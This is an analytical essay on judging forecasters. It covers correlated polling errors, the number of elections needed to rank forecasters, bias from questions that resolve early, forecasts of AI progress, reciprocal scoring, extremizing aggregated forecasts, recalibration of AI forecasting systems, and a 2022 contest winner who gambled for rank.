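The Princeton Election Consortium, a poll-based forecasting site, made the same mistake in 2016 when it gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of becoming president. Its post-election article *Looking ahead* explains that the site had underestimated the correlated part of the polling error by a factor of five, which is why its figure was higher than those on other sites. Nothing suggests that this was a gamble, but if Clinton had won, the most extreme forecast would have had the best score.

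Later forecasters took correlated errors seriously. 538's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away* (2024) warns that polls which overestimate a candidate tend to do so across the board. Six days before the election, 538 gave Trump a 52% chance and Harris 48%, yet also gave a 60% chance that one of them would win more than 300 electoral votes. (A candidate needs 270.)

Nate Silver, who founded that site but had since left, ran his own model. The seven main swing states can split between two candidates in 128 ways. In late September 2024, Silver reported in *The 128 paths to the White House* that the most common split came up 15,273 times in 70,000 simulations, and the rarest came up twice. If the splits had been equally likely, each would have come up about 547 times.

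In the model's final run, Trump won all seven states in 20% of simulations and Harris did so in 14%, according to Silver's post-election article (2024). If the states had been independent coin tosses, the chance of a sweep by either side would have been 1.6%. Trump did win all seven. A forecaster who gave him a 90% chance in each would have averaged a Brier score of 0.01 on those states, against 0.25 for one who said 50%. If Harris had swept them instead, the bolder forecaster would have scored 0.81.

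It is hard to learn much from success in a single election, because being right in several states that move together is not much more impressive than being right in one. Chernov and colleagues report that their final forecasts were more confident than market prices and closer to the results, but they acknowledge that one election can't reliably show whether their confidence was justified.

### How many elections it takes to rank forecasters

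*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections are needed to judge forecasters, starting with national winners only. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight (later renamed 538) did over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of beating a coin-tosser. One who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

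Using the roughly 50 state results from each election speeds this up less than one might expect, as Grimmer and colleagues explain with a formula equivalent to the one for the effective number of questions. If a forecaster's successes in different states had a correlation of just 0.1, 50 states would count as about 8.5 independent tests. At the same correlation, using the country's thousands of counties could not bring the total above ten per election. Neighbouring counties are likely to be more strongly correlated than states, which would lower that limit.

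They also ran a more realistic simulation, which treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the exact truth and used it to generate national election maps with correlated state results. They then counted how many elections it would take to distinguish the model, a perfect forecaster in this simulation, from four rivals at the usual 95% level.

| Rival forecast | Elections needed, using state Brier scores | Elections needed, using absolute error in electoral votes |
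|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt (a prediction market) | 22 | 44 |

Even with state results, it would take between 56 and 88 years to tell the perfect forecaster from its rivals. The electoral-vote figures vary so much partly because a forecast that is worse on the average state can still get the national total about right if its errors are in small or safe states. The simulation also makes the task easier than it really is, because it repeats the same election under the same conditions. In reality, polling methods and voters change, and the best forecaster in one decade might not be the best in the next.

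Several forecasters objected to the comparison with coin tossing. Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, argues that it ignores information by counting only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and predicting the Republican landslide of 1984 is much harder than calling a toss-up. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, whom Gelman quotes, adds that a coin-tosser doesn't know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican, and so would quickly fall behind over all the states.

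In their response, which Gelman also prints, Grimmer and colleagues stand by their calculation. If a forecaster who was right 85% of the time had started in 1980, it would on average have taken until 2028 to distinguish them from a coin-tosser. It would take even longer to distinguish them from someone who could at least spot the obvious elections.

Gelman seems right that margins and safe states expose bad forecasts quickly. But they are much less useful for telling good forecasters apart, because good forecasters all know that Wyoming is safe and read the same polls. Margins are also correlated, since a polling error that favours one candidate usually affects many states at once. Gelman agrees with his opponents that good forecasters are hard to separate. He thinks the evidence can rule out forecasts such as a 99% chance for Clinton, but that it's "pretty much impossible" to choose between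 reasonable forecasts, including the model he was helping to build for The Economist, by their accuracy alone.

Berry (2024) is more optimistic in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*. He argues that a variety of statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in a reasonable time, and that the main forecasts to have survived many elections are probably informative. But to rank forecasters, an organiser has to show that some forecasts are better than others, not just that they are informative.

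## What late resolution adds

In the biased-coin example with 100 questions, a bettor who guesses the coin correctly finishes about 5.7 nats ahead of the honest forecaster on average. This assumes all the questions resolve together, so nobody can learn from early answers. If the questions resolve one by one and the honest forecaster revises the remaining forecasts after each answer, they never fall more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, behind.

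Late resolution also distorts a contest's interim standings, because many questions can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. This favours forecasters who give high probabilities, even if their forecasts eventually turn out to be wrong.

### Learning from early answers

The honest forecaster starts at 50%. If the first question resolves Yes, the coin now has a 2/3 chance of favouring Yes, so the next forecast should be (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. Each further Yes doubles the odds that the coin favours Yes, and each No halves them. Once Yes answers outnumber No answers by five, the odds are 32 to 1 and the honest forecast is 65.7%, almost the same as the bettor's 66.7%. If the coin favours Yes, reaching a lead of five takes 15 questions on average.

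The ln 2 limit comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence of answers is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. These are exactly the probabilities that an updating forecaster reports along the way. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence at the start. The honest forecaster thinks the coin is equally likely to have fallen either way, so for them this probability is

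P(honest) = ½ P(always 2/3) + ½ P(always 1/3),

where the terms on the right are the probabilities that the two bettors give to the same sequence. Neither can be negative, so the honest forecaster's probability is at least half of the better bettor's. Taking logarithms, the honest total is at most ln 2 lower. This is true of every possible sequence of answers, however long or unlikely.

| Forecaster | Expected total log score over 100 questions |
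|---|---|
| Bettor who guessed the coin correctly | −63.7 |
| Honest, with questions resolving one by one | −64.3 |
| Honest, with all questions resolving together | −69.3 |
| Bettor who guessed wrong | −86.8 |

The lucky bettor still ranks first. The honest forecaster's probability is the average of the two bettors' probabilities, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. An updating forecaster can at best tie, and only if there are equally many Yes and No answers. A forecaster who ignores the early answers and stays at 50% has a better chance of coming first, at 4%, despite a much worse expected score.

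But early answers make it much easier for a forecaster with real knowledge to overtake the bettor. Suppose the contest also has some independent questions with a true chance of 80%. The honest forecaster says 80%, while the bettor says 70%. The honest forecaster gains an average of about 0.026 nats on the bettor per question, so it takes about 27 of these questions to close a gap of ln 2 nats and about 220 to close a gap of 5.7 nats.

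The same argument works for more than two scenarios. A forecaster who initially gives a scenario probability w can fall at most −ln w nats behind a rival who answers as if that scenario were certain. With ten equally likely scenarios, the limit is 2.3 nats, and for a scenario the forecaster considered 1% likely, it is 4.6 nats.

Resolving questions one at a time narrows the gap only if forecasters can revise their forecasts as the answers arrive. News can help as much as a resolution does. After the 2024 US election, for example, anyone who could still revise a forecast about 2025 knew who would be president. Forecasters could also limit the gap to ln 2 without any updating by submitting a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every combination of answers.

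### Why the early answers are mostly Yes

A question like "Will X happen by date D?" can resolve Yes as soon as X happens, but it can't resolve No until D. (A question about whether something will last until D can resolve No early, but not Yes.) The questions that have resolved before their deadlines are therefore an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose there are 100 independent events, each with a 40% chance of happening within five years. If the risk is constant, about ten will happen in the first year, and the other 90 questions will stay open. On those ten, a forecaster who said 40% has an average Brier score of 0.36, while one who said 80% has 0.04 (lower is better). After five years, with about 40 Yes answers and 60 No answers, the first forecaster averages 0.24 and the second 0.40, but the second may have led the leaderboard for years before then.

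*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes how this problem can make accurate forecasts look too low. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. It put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 around Ridgecrest at less than 10%, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. Anyone who judges the forecasts only by earthquakes that have already happened will think the forecasts underestimated the risk. But questions about areas that haven't had such an earthquake can't resolve No until 2038.

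To isolate the effect, Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one happening by its deadline. He then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points, using only the questions that had resolved by then. At the first nine, these events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The discrepancy disappeared only at the end, when every deadline had passed.

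He found the same bias in Metaculus data, which covered 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the frequency of Yes answers relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. That is a small shift in absolute terms, but a large one for 1.7% of the sample to cause.

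Lehmann's remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled date has passed, even if it resolved earlier. Metaculus makes this adjustment in its public track record. Any contest with provisional standings, such as ForecastBench, has to decide how to treat questions that resolve early. Leaving them out wastes data, and for the earthquake forecasts it would mean waiting until 2038. Lehmann therefore prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that an organiser can score the years that have passed. Neither solution addresses shared uncertainty.

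The order in which scores arrive may also change what people forecast. Lehmann points out that impatient forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance of events that could happen early. Suppose someone believes an event has a 40% chance of happening before a distant deadline, and cares half as much about a score that arrives at the deadline as about one that arrives sooner. They give Yes a weight of 0.4 and No a weight of 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the forecast with the best expected Brier score under those weights is 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. Dropping the questions that resolve early can't fix this, because the forecasters aren't reporting what they believe.

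There is some evidence that forecasts about unscheduled events are less well calibrated. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that poor calibration added about 0.011 to the average Brier score on events that could happen at any time, compared with 0.0023 on events with a fixed date. Moderate misreporting seemed to be common, and it had little to do with how many forecasts someone had made. But some of the difference might be honest error, since it is hard to judge both whether and when something will happen.

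### Forecasts of AI progress as a shared bet

Questions about AI benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and new capabilities all depend on how fast AI advances. Many are also about whether something will happen by a certain date, so they can resolve early only if progress is fast. Someone who bets on fast progress therefore does well in the provisional standings, and does well in the final standings too if progress turns out to be fast.

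Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also counts AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

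Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

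This ranking mixes company leaders' public statements with answers to survey questions, so it is not a formal leaderboard. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and might well have done so even if progress had been about to slow. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

Todd's account of his own errors closely resembles the biased-coin example. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and it was unclear whether this would continue or progress would return to its earlier pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. An honest forecaster should do roughly that if both are equally likely, but if the faster trend continues, those forecasts lose on almost every question to those of someone who simply assumed it would.

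But he also made a mistake that wasn't bad luck. He hadn't fully appreciated that, for a steadily improving AI, going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Over the nine months to spring 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

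If superforecasters misjudged one uncertainty shared by many AI benchmarks, a long list of misses may amount to only a few independent errors, and so be weaker evidence that they are bad at predicting AI. Repeated misses are harder to excuse, because forecasters should have learned from the earlier ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have been too slow every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a forecasting problem at all.

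The record over longer periods is less one-sided. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that in 2022 their forecasts looked "just right" overall. By 2026, however, a similar group seemed far too cautious. Each period gives an organiser little more than one new observation of how well people predict the speed of AI.

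### Separating skill from a bet on speed

A forecaster who understands AI should know which things will move first, not just that everything will move quickly. A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 shows how much this matters. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, except for the last column, which divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was still open.

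| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain as a share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |

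Making all the median forecasts more aggressive would have improved their accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified. People in this survey who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to give more aggressive forecasts, but their benchmark forecasts scored about the same as those of people who expected it later. More aggressive forecasts would have been more accurate on revenue. The median forecaster expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

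Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of 111 ranges contained it. These weren't 111 independent tests of calibration, because all the ranges were for the same revenue figure and one surprise was enough to make many people wrong at once.

One way to remove the effect of speed is to ask which of two things will happen first, or which will be further along on a given date. At the start of the survey, the best SWE-bench Verified score was 37 points above the best Cybench score. The median forecasts implied a 26-point lead at the end of 2025, but Cybench finished about one point ahead. Anyone who had given Cybench a high probability of finishing ahead would have shown an understanding of AI that they couldn't have shown by betting on speed alone.

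Ordinary scores can miss this kind of understanding. Suppose three milestones are reached after six months, one year and two years. One forecaster predicted one, two and four years, getting the order and relative spacing right but doubling every time. Another predicted two years, one year and six months, getting the average right but the order reversed. The second forecaster's total error is smaller, at 3 years against 3.5. If an organiser multiplied each forecaster's times by the single factor that fitted best, the first forecaster would have no error left.

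AI 2027 also did better on overall speed than on some of the details. It predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at about the expected pace. Revenue grew faster than the scenario implied. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

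Comparing milestones leaves some shared uncertainty. Whether AI passes a test before the next election still depends on how fast AI progresses, because the election date is fixed. Forecasters might also disagree about how quickly new capabilities affect the economy, which would influence many comparisons at once. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

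### Reciprocal scoring as a substitute for waiting

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, lets an organiser score forecasters before the questions resolve. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into independent groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural one to converge on.

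In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the incentives with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they could settle on any of these numbers. But suppose everyone knows that one of them always does the careful modelling, and that anyone else who did it would get the same answer. The other two can then win only by doing the modelling too.

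In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people forecast things like COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal group could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group's. On a second measure, which also took account of how uncertain people said they were, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the control group.

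This shows that people try harder when they have to match skilled forecasters, but every question resolved within a month, so it doesn't show that skilled forecasters are right about distant events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for subjects where those are hard to use.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss several ways reciprocal scoring can go wrong. Forecasters might be lazy or collude with a friend in the other group. They might also report what they expect others to believe, either because they think the others are biased or because they know something the others don't. The researchers propose using large groups to deal with private information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only about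 0.5%. This works for facts that people can look up, but not for an unusual judgement that few share.

A prediction about other people's opinions is also easy to mistake for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert answered 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report originally presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute changed the wording after critics objected. Someone who is certain that AI will advance rapidly could still answer 23% if they expect the panel to disagree about it.

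The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring for forecasts of AI progress is that skilled people can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose someone had given a 60% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, when top forecasters said 5%. Reciprocal scoring would have given them a penalty of 0.55², or about 0.30, and the forecasters who said 5% no penalty. By the Brier score, where lower is better, the 60% forecast scored 0.16 and the 5% forecast 0.90.

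Reciprocal scoring discourages extreme betting. In the biased-coin example, if everyone else says 1/2, a bettor who says 2/3 loses 0.028 on every question, however the coins land. But someone who says 2/3 because they have found out how the coin fell loses the same amount.

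## Extremizing a crowd's forecast and gambling for rank

A forecast that someone has pushed towards 0% or 100% with a formula can be a gamble or the best available estimate, just as a forecast of 2/3 can. People who combine a crowd's forecasts often extremize the average, which means moving it away from 50%. In den Rooijen's simulations, the contestant who changed 75% to 86% did much the same to an individual forecast.

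Extremizing a crowd's forecast and gambling for rank differ in their effect on the expected score. A good adjustment to a crowd's average improves the expected score, so it would be worth making even without a ranking. The contestant's change made the expected score worse and made sense only because it raised the chance of coming first.

The usual formula replaces a probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

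where the exponent a sets the strength of the change. An exponent of 1 leaves every forecast alone. With an exponent of 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and 30% becomes about 16%. This is the same as squaring the odds, from 7 to 3 up to 49 to 9. A forecast of 50% stays at 50% whatever the exponent.

### Why a crowd's average is too cautious

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains the main reason with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the result should give a 2/3 probability that the coin has two heads.

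Now suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is 2/3. But if they saw different flips of the same coin, they have seen two heads between them, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. The average is 2/3 in both cases, and an exponent of 2 turns it into 4/5.

This improves the expected Brier score by about 0.018 if the forecasters saw different flips, and worsens it by about as much if they saw the same one. You can't tell which happened from the two forecasts alone. Most real crowds are somewhere in between, because people read some, but not all, of the same news. Satopää and colleagues show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so a team whose members share everything they know should need little or none.

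Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, also give this explanation. Sensible forecasters know they are missing some of the evidence, so they stay closer to 50%. The crowd as a whole is missing less evidence, but its average is just as cautious.

Their other reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Suppose the best forecast is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster's odds are four times too high, giving 98.7%, and another's are four times too low, giving 82.6%. The two errors are equally large in terms of odds, but the forecasts average about 91%. The median of a large crowd avoids this problem, and averaging the logarithms of the odds arguably does too, but neither fixes the problem of scattered evidence.

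The formula also treats 50% as the starting point for someone with no evidence, which can make it move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a kind of event happens 5% of the time, and two forecasters each find an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Together, the two pieces justify a forecast of about 54%. But an exponent of 2 cuts the average from 20% to 6%, because 20% is below 50%. For forecasts of quantities, Satopää and Ungar (2015) avoid this by moving the average away from the quantity's usual mean.

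### How well extremizing has held up

The best-known success is the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2013. The tournament had more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's extremizing algorithm with a 35% improvement over an unweighted average. Recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets are credited with only about 10% each.

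Some of this success may have been luck. One researcher reportedly said that later data made the algorithm's results look like a fluke, though this was a remark in conversation, not a published finding. Caution is also warranted more generally because harmful extremizing usually looks good. Suppose the right forecast is 90% and someone raises it to 95%. This improves the Brier score by 0.0075 nine times out of ten and worsens it by 0.0925 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.0025. After 100 independent questions of this kind, someone who raised every forecast still has about a 21% chance of being ahead of someone who stayed at 90%.

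A larger test gives better evidence that extremizing works. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared several ways of combining forecasts on 899 Metaculus questions. Averaging the forecasters' log odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave an average log score of −0.370 (higher is better). Extremizing with the exponent that worked best in hindsight, 1.55, raised the score to −0.350.

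Sevilla worried that an exponent chosen in hindsight might fit only chance results in those questions, so he also tried one that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large crowds. It scored −0.351, almost as well as the fitted exponent. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved Yes, rather than away from 50% raised the score to −0.340, although nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

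In theory, √3 is the exponent that does best in the worst case, across the many ways information could be spread among forecasters if each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. In a comment on Sevilla's article, Neyman suggests that crowds who agree closely should need less extremizing, because their members probably know the same things. He also thinks the choice of exponent should ultimately be based on evidence rather than theory.

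Adjusting the crowd's forecast made little difference in a 2022 contest that Neyman helped run, in which 508 people made forecasts. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reports that, on 61 of the 71 questions, a simple average of everyone's forecasts reached the 84th percentile of entrants and an adjusted aggregate reached the 85th. Choosing better forecasters helped much more, since an average of just 12 superforecasters reached the 97th percentile. But percentiles are ranks, so they don't show how much the adjustment improved the score. The questions also covered only a single year's events.

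### Why one shared uncertainty gives the wrong exponent

An exponent fitted to past questions is unreliable if those questions shared an uncertainty. Suppose the hidden coin in the biased-coin example has a 75% chance of favouring Yes, instead of 50%. The honest forecast for each question is then (3/4 × 2/3) + (1/4 × 1/3) = 7/12, or about 58%. If everyone in the crowd reports this forecast, there is no extra evidence to combine, and the right exponent is 1.

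An organiser who looks back at thousands of resolved questions will reach a different conclusion. If the coin favoured Yes, about two-thirds of the questions resolved Yes, and the best exponent in hindsight is about 2.1, which turns 58% into 67%. If the coin favoured No, the best exponent is about −2.1, which turns 58% into 33%. Adding more questions only makes the organiser more certain of one of these wrong answers. Rewording half the questions so that No becomes the more likely answer doesn't help, because the formula treats Yes and No symmetrically.

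Suppose the organiser then uses 2.1 on a new set of questions with its own hidden coin, believing that this only corrects the crowd's caution. In effect, they have become an extreme bettor. Three times out of four, using 2.1 improves the expected Brier score by about 0.007 per question. The rest of the time it worsens the score by about 0.049, so on average it worsens the score by about 0.007.

The organiser has to test the exponent on questions that depend on different uncertainties from the ones used to fit it, such as questions about other elections or other years. A common safeguard is to leave out one question at a time, fit the exponent to the others, and test it on the one left out. This doesn't work here because the outcomes of the other questions still reveal how the shared uncertainty resolved.

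### When exaggerated forecasts make a better average

Forecasters who exaggerate to win can accidentally improve a crowd's average. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) models a contest to guess an unknown quantity, with a prize for the closest guess. Each forecaster has both shared and private information. In equilibrium, they exaggerate their private information, and their average forecast is more accurate than it would have been if they had forecast honestly.

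Suppose, for example, that ten people have all seen a published estimate of 100, and each also has an independent private estimate that is just as reliable. An honest forecaster gives the two equal weight, so if the private estimates average 120, the honest forecasts average 110. But the ten private estimates together deserve ten times as much weight as the published one, so the best combined forecast is about 118. If everyone instead puts three-quarters of the weight on their private estimate, the average rises to 115, which is closer to the best forecast even though each person's own forecast is less accurate.

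This result assumes the organiser takes a simple average and the forecasters all know how the shared and private information is structured. Witkowski and colleagues reply that other ways of combining forecasts, such as extremizing, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. In the example, an organiser could work out the private estimates from honest forecasts and reach 118. To do the same with exaggerated forecasts, the organiser would also have to know how much people had exaggerated.

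The result also gives little reassurance about extreme bettors, because they may have no private information to exaggerate. In the original biased-coin example, if half of them say 2/3 and half say 1/3, their average is 1/2, which is no better than one honest forecast. If they all choose the same side, the average is as bad as each of their forecasts.

### Recalibrating AI forecasts

Developers of AI forecasting systems use similar methods, such as Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log odds by one number and then adds another. If the added number is zero, this is the same as the extremizing formula. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) recommends Platt scaling because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, for example 60% when the true probability is 85%.

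Another method is to run the same model several times and average its answers. Suppose two runs give 40% and 80%. If the answer is Yes, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If the answer is No, the runs average 0.40, while 60% scores 0.36. The averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the runs do on average, so this method never depends on a gamble. A single run can still score better than the averaged forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one will.

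The same research group at Bridgewater, an investment firm, tested both methods on ForecastBench questions in 2025 and again in 2026. The second test, reported in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The table gives Brier scores. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the two tests used different questions.

| Method | 2025 test | 2026 test |
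|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Platt scaling with √3 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

Averaging helped both times. Platt scaling helped in 2025 but made the forecasts slightly worse in 2026 with the same exponent. One possible reason is that the researchers scaled the average of ten runs in 2025 but appear to have scaled single runs in 2026. A single run has more random error than an average, and extremizing magnifies that error.

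In the 2025 test, the improvement also depended on which questions were used to fit the exponent. When Alur and colleagues fitted the scaling to the same benchmark, leaving out one question at a time, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different set of questions, the score fell to 0.1104, about half the improvement. They chose √3 for their system to avoid overfitting to one benchmark.

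They also point out that people's forecasts can be scaled too, so a fair comparison between AI and superforecasters should adjust both. On the questions in their comparison, the best exponent was 1.72 for superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. This might mean that both were too cautious, or that the more likely outcome happened unusually often in that set.

The benefit of recalibration also depends on the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though averaging up to five runs did help. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, scaling added 1.48 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score, but only 0.72 points when the model could see market prices or other crowd forecasts. Murphy warns that these tests may be too optimistic, because the data used to fit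 the scaling could include forecasts of the same question from other dates.

Recalibration helps poorly calibrated models more. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. The scaling barely changed how well any of the models distinguished likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

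Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement by using the model's reasoning as well as its probabilities. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A second model then read the reasoning behind these forecasts and revised them together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. When the second model saw only the probabilities, the score fell by 2.7%.

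## What winners of real contests say they did

Some people who finished at or near the top of real contests say they aimed for a high rank even though this lowered their expected score. The clearest example comes from a 2022 contest in which one war affected the answers to many questions.

### A bet on the invasion of Ukraine

A forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, had 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow Jones would end the year above 35,000. The organisers used a log score with the sign reversed, so lower was better and a perfect score was 0. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 40.21, and 11% of entrants did worse.

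The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, scored 25.68. He would have got the same score by giving about 64% to the correct answer on every question.

Entries closed on 14 February. Sam Marks, one of the organisers, wrote in the contest description that entrants weren't allowed to look at prediction markets or spend more than five minutes researching a question. They could see Alexander's own forecasts, which were also used for any questions they left blank. This gave them some idea of what their rivals would forecast.

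Kupyn says he tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. He looked for forecasts that had a high chance of being right relative to the number of rivals making similar ones. Suppose 488 entrants make forecasts that fit a scenario with a 60% chance, and the other 20 make forecasts that fit a scenario with a 40% chance. If everyone in the group that turns out to be right is equally likely to win, each entrant in the large group has about a 0.12% chance of winning, and each entrant in the small group has a 2% chance.

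Kupyn thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade. He also thought an invasion would cause surprises in inflation and asset prices, so he gave those surprises higher probabilities than he would have if he had considered each question alone. He wanted "a high-variance (or leveraged) outcome", because coming last was no worse than coming second. Russia invaded ten days after entries closed. He thinks that without the invasion his forecasts would have been much worse than the average entrant's.

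This is very close to the extreme bettor's strategy, but some of what Kupyn did may have been honest. Suppose an economic surprise has an 80% chance if Russia invades and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Someone who gives the invasion a 65% chance should give the surprise 66%. Someone with good reasons to give the invasion 80% should give the surprise 72%. Only a forecaster who treats the invasion as certain would give the surprise 80%. Going from 66% to 72% reflects a different opinion about the war, while going from 72% to 80% is a gamble. Both improve the score if Russia invades, so we can't tell from Kupyn's result how much was honest opinion and how much was gambling.

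His opinion about the war was reasonable. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* shows that the site's forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 52% on 18 January and 65% on 12 February, two days before the contest closed. If 65% was about right, betting everything on an invasion would have failed roughly one time in three.

The other entrants weren't complacent about the economy either. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who looked through the contest data reported that Alexander had given an 80% chance that inflation would stay below 3%, while the average entrant gave only 51%. Someone who gave 80% to higher inflation would still have gained about 0.49 nats over the average forecast on that question. But inflation was already high before the invasion, so this forecast might well have been right without a war, and Kupyn may be exaggerating how badly he would have done without one.

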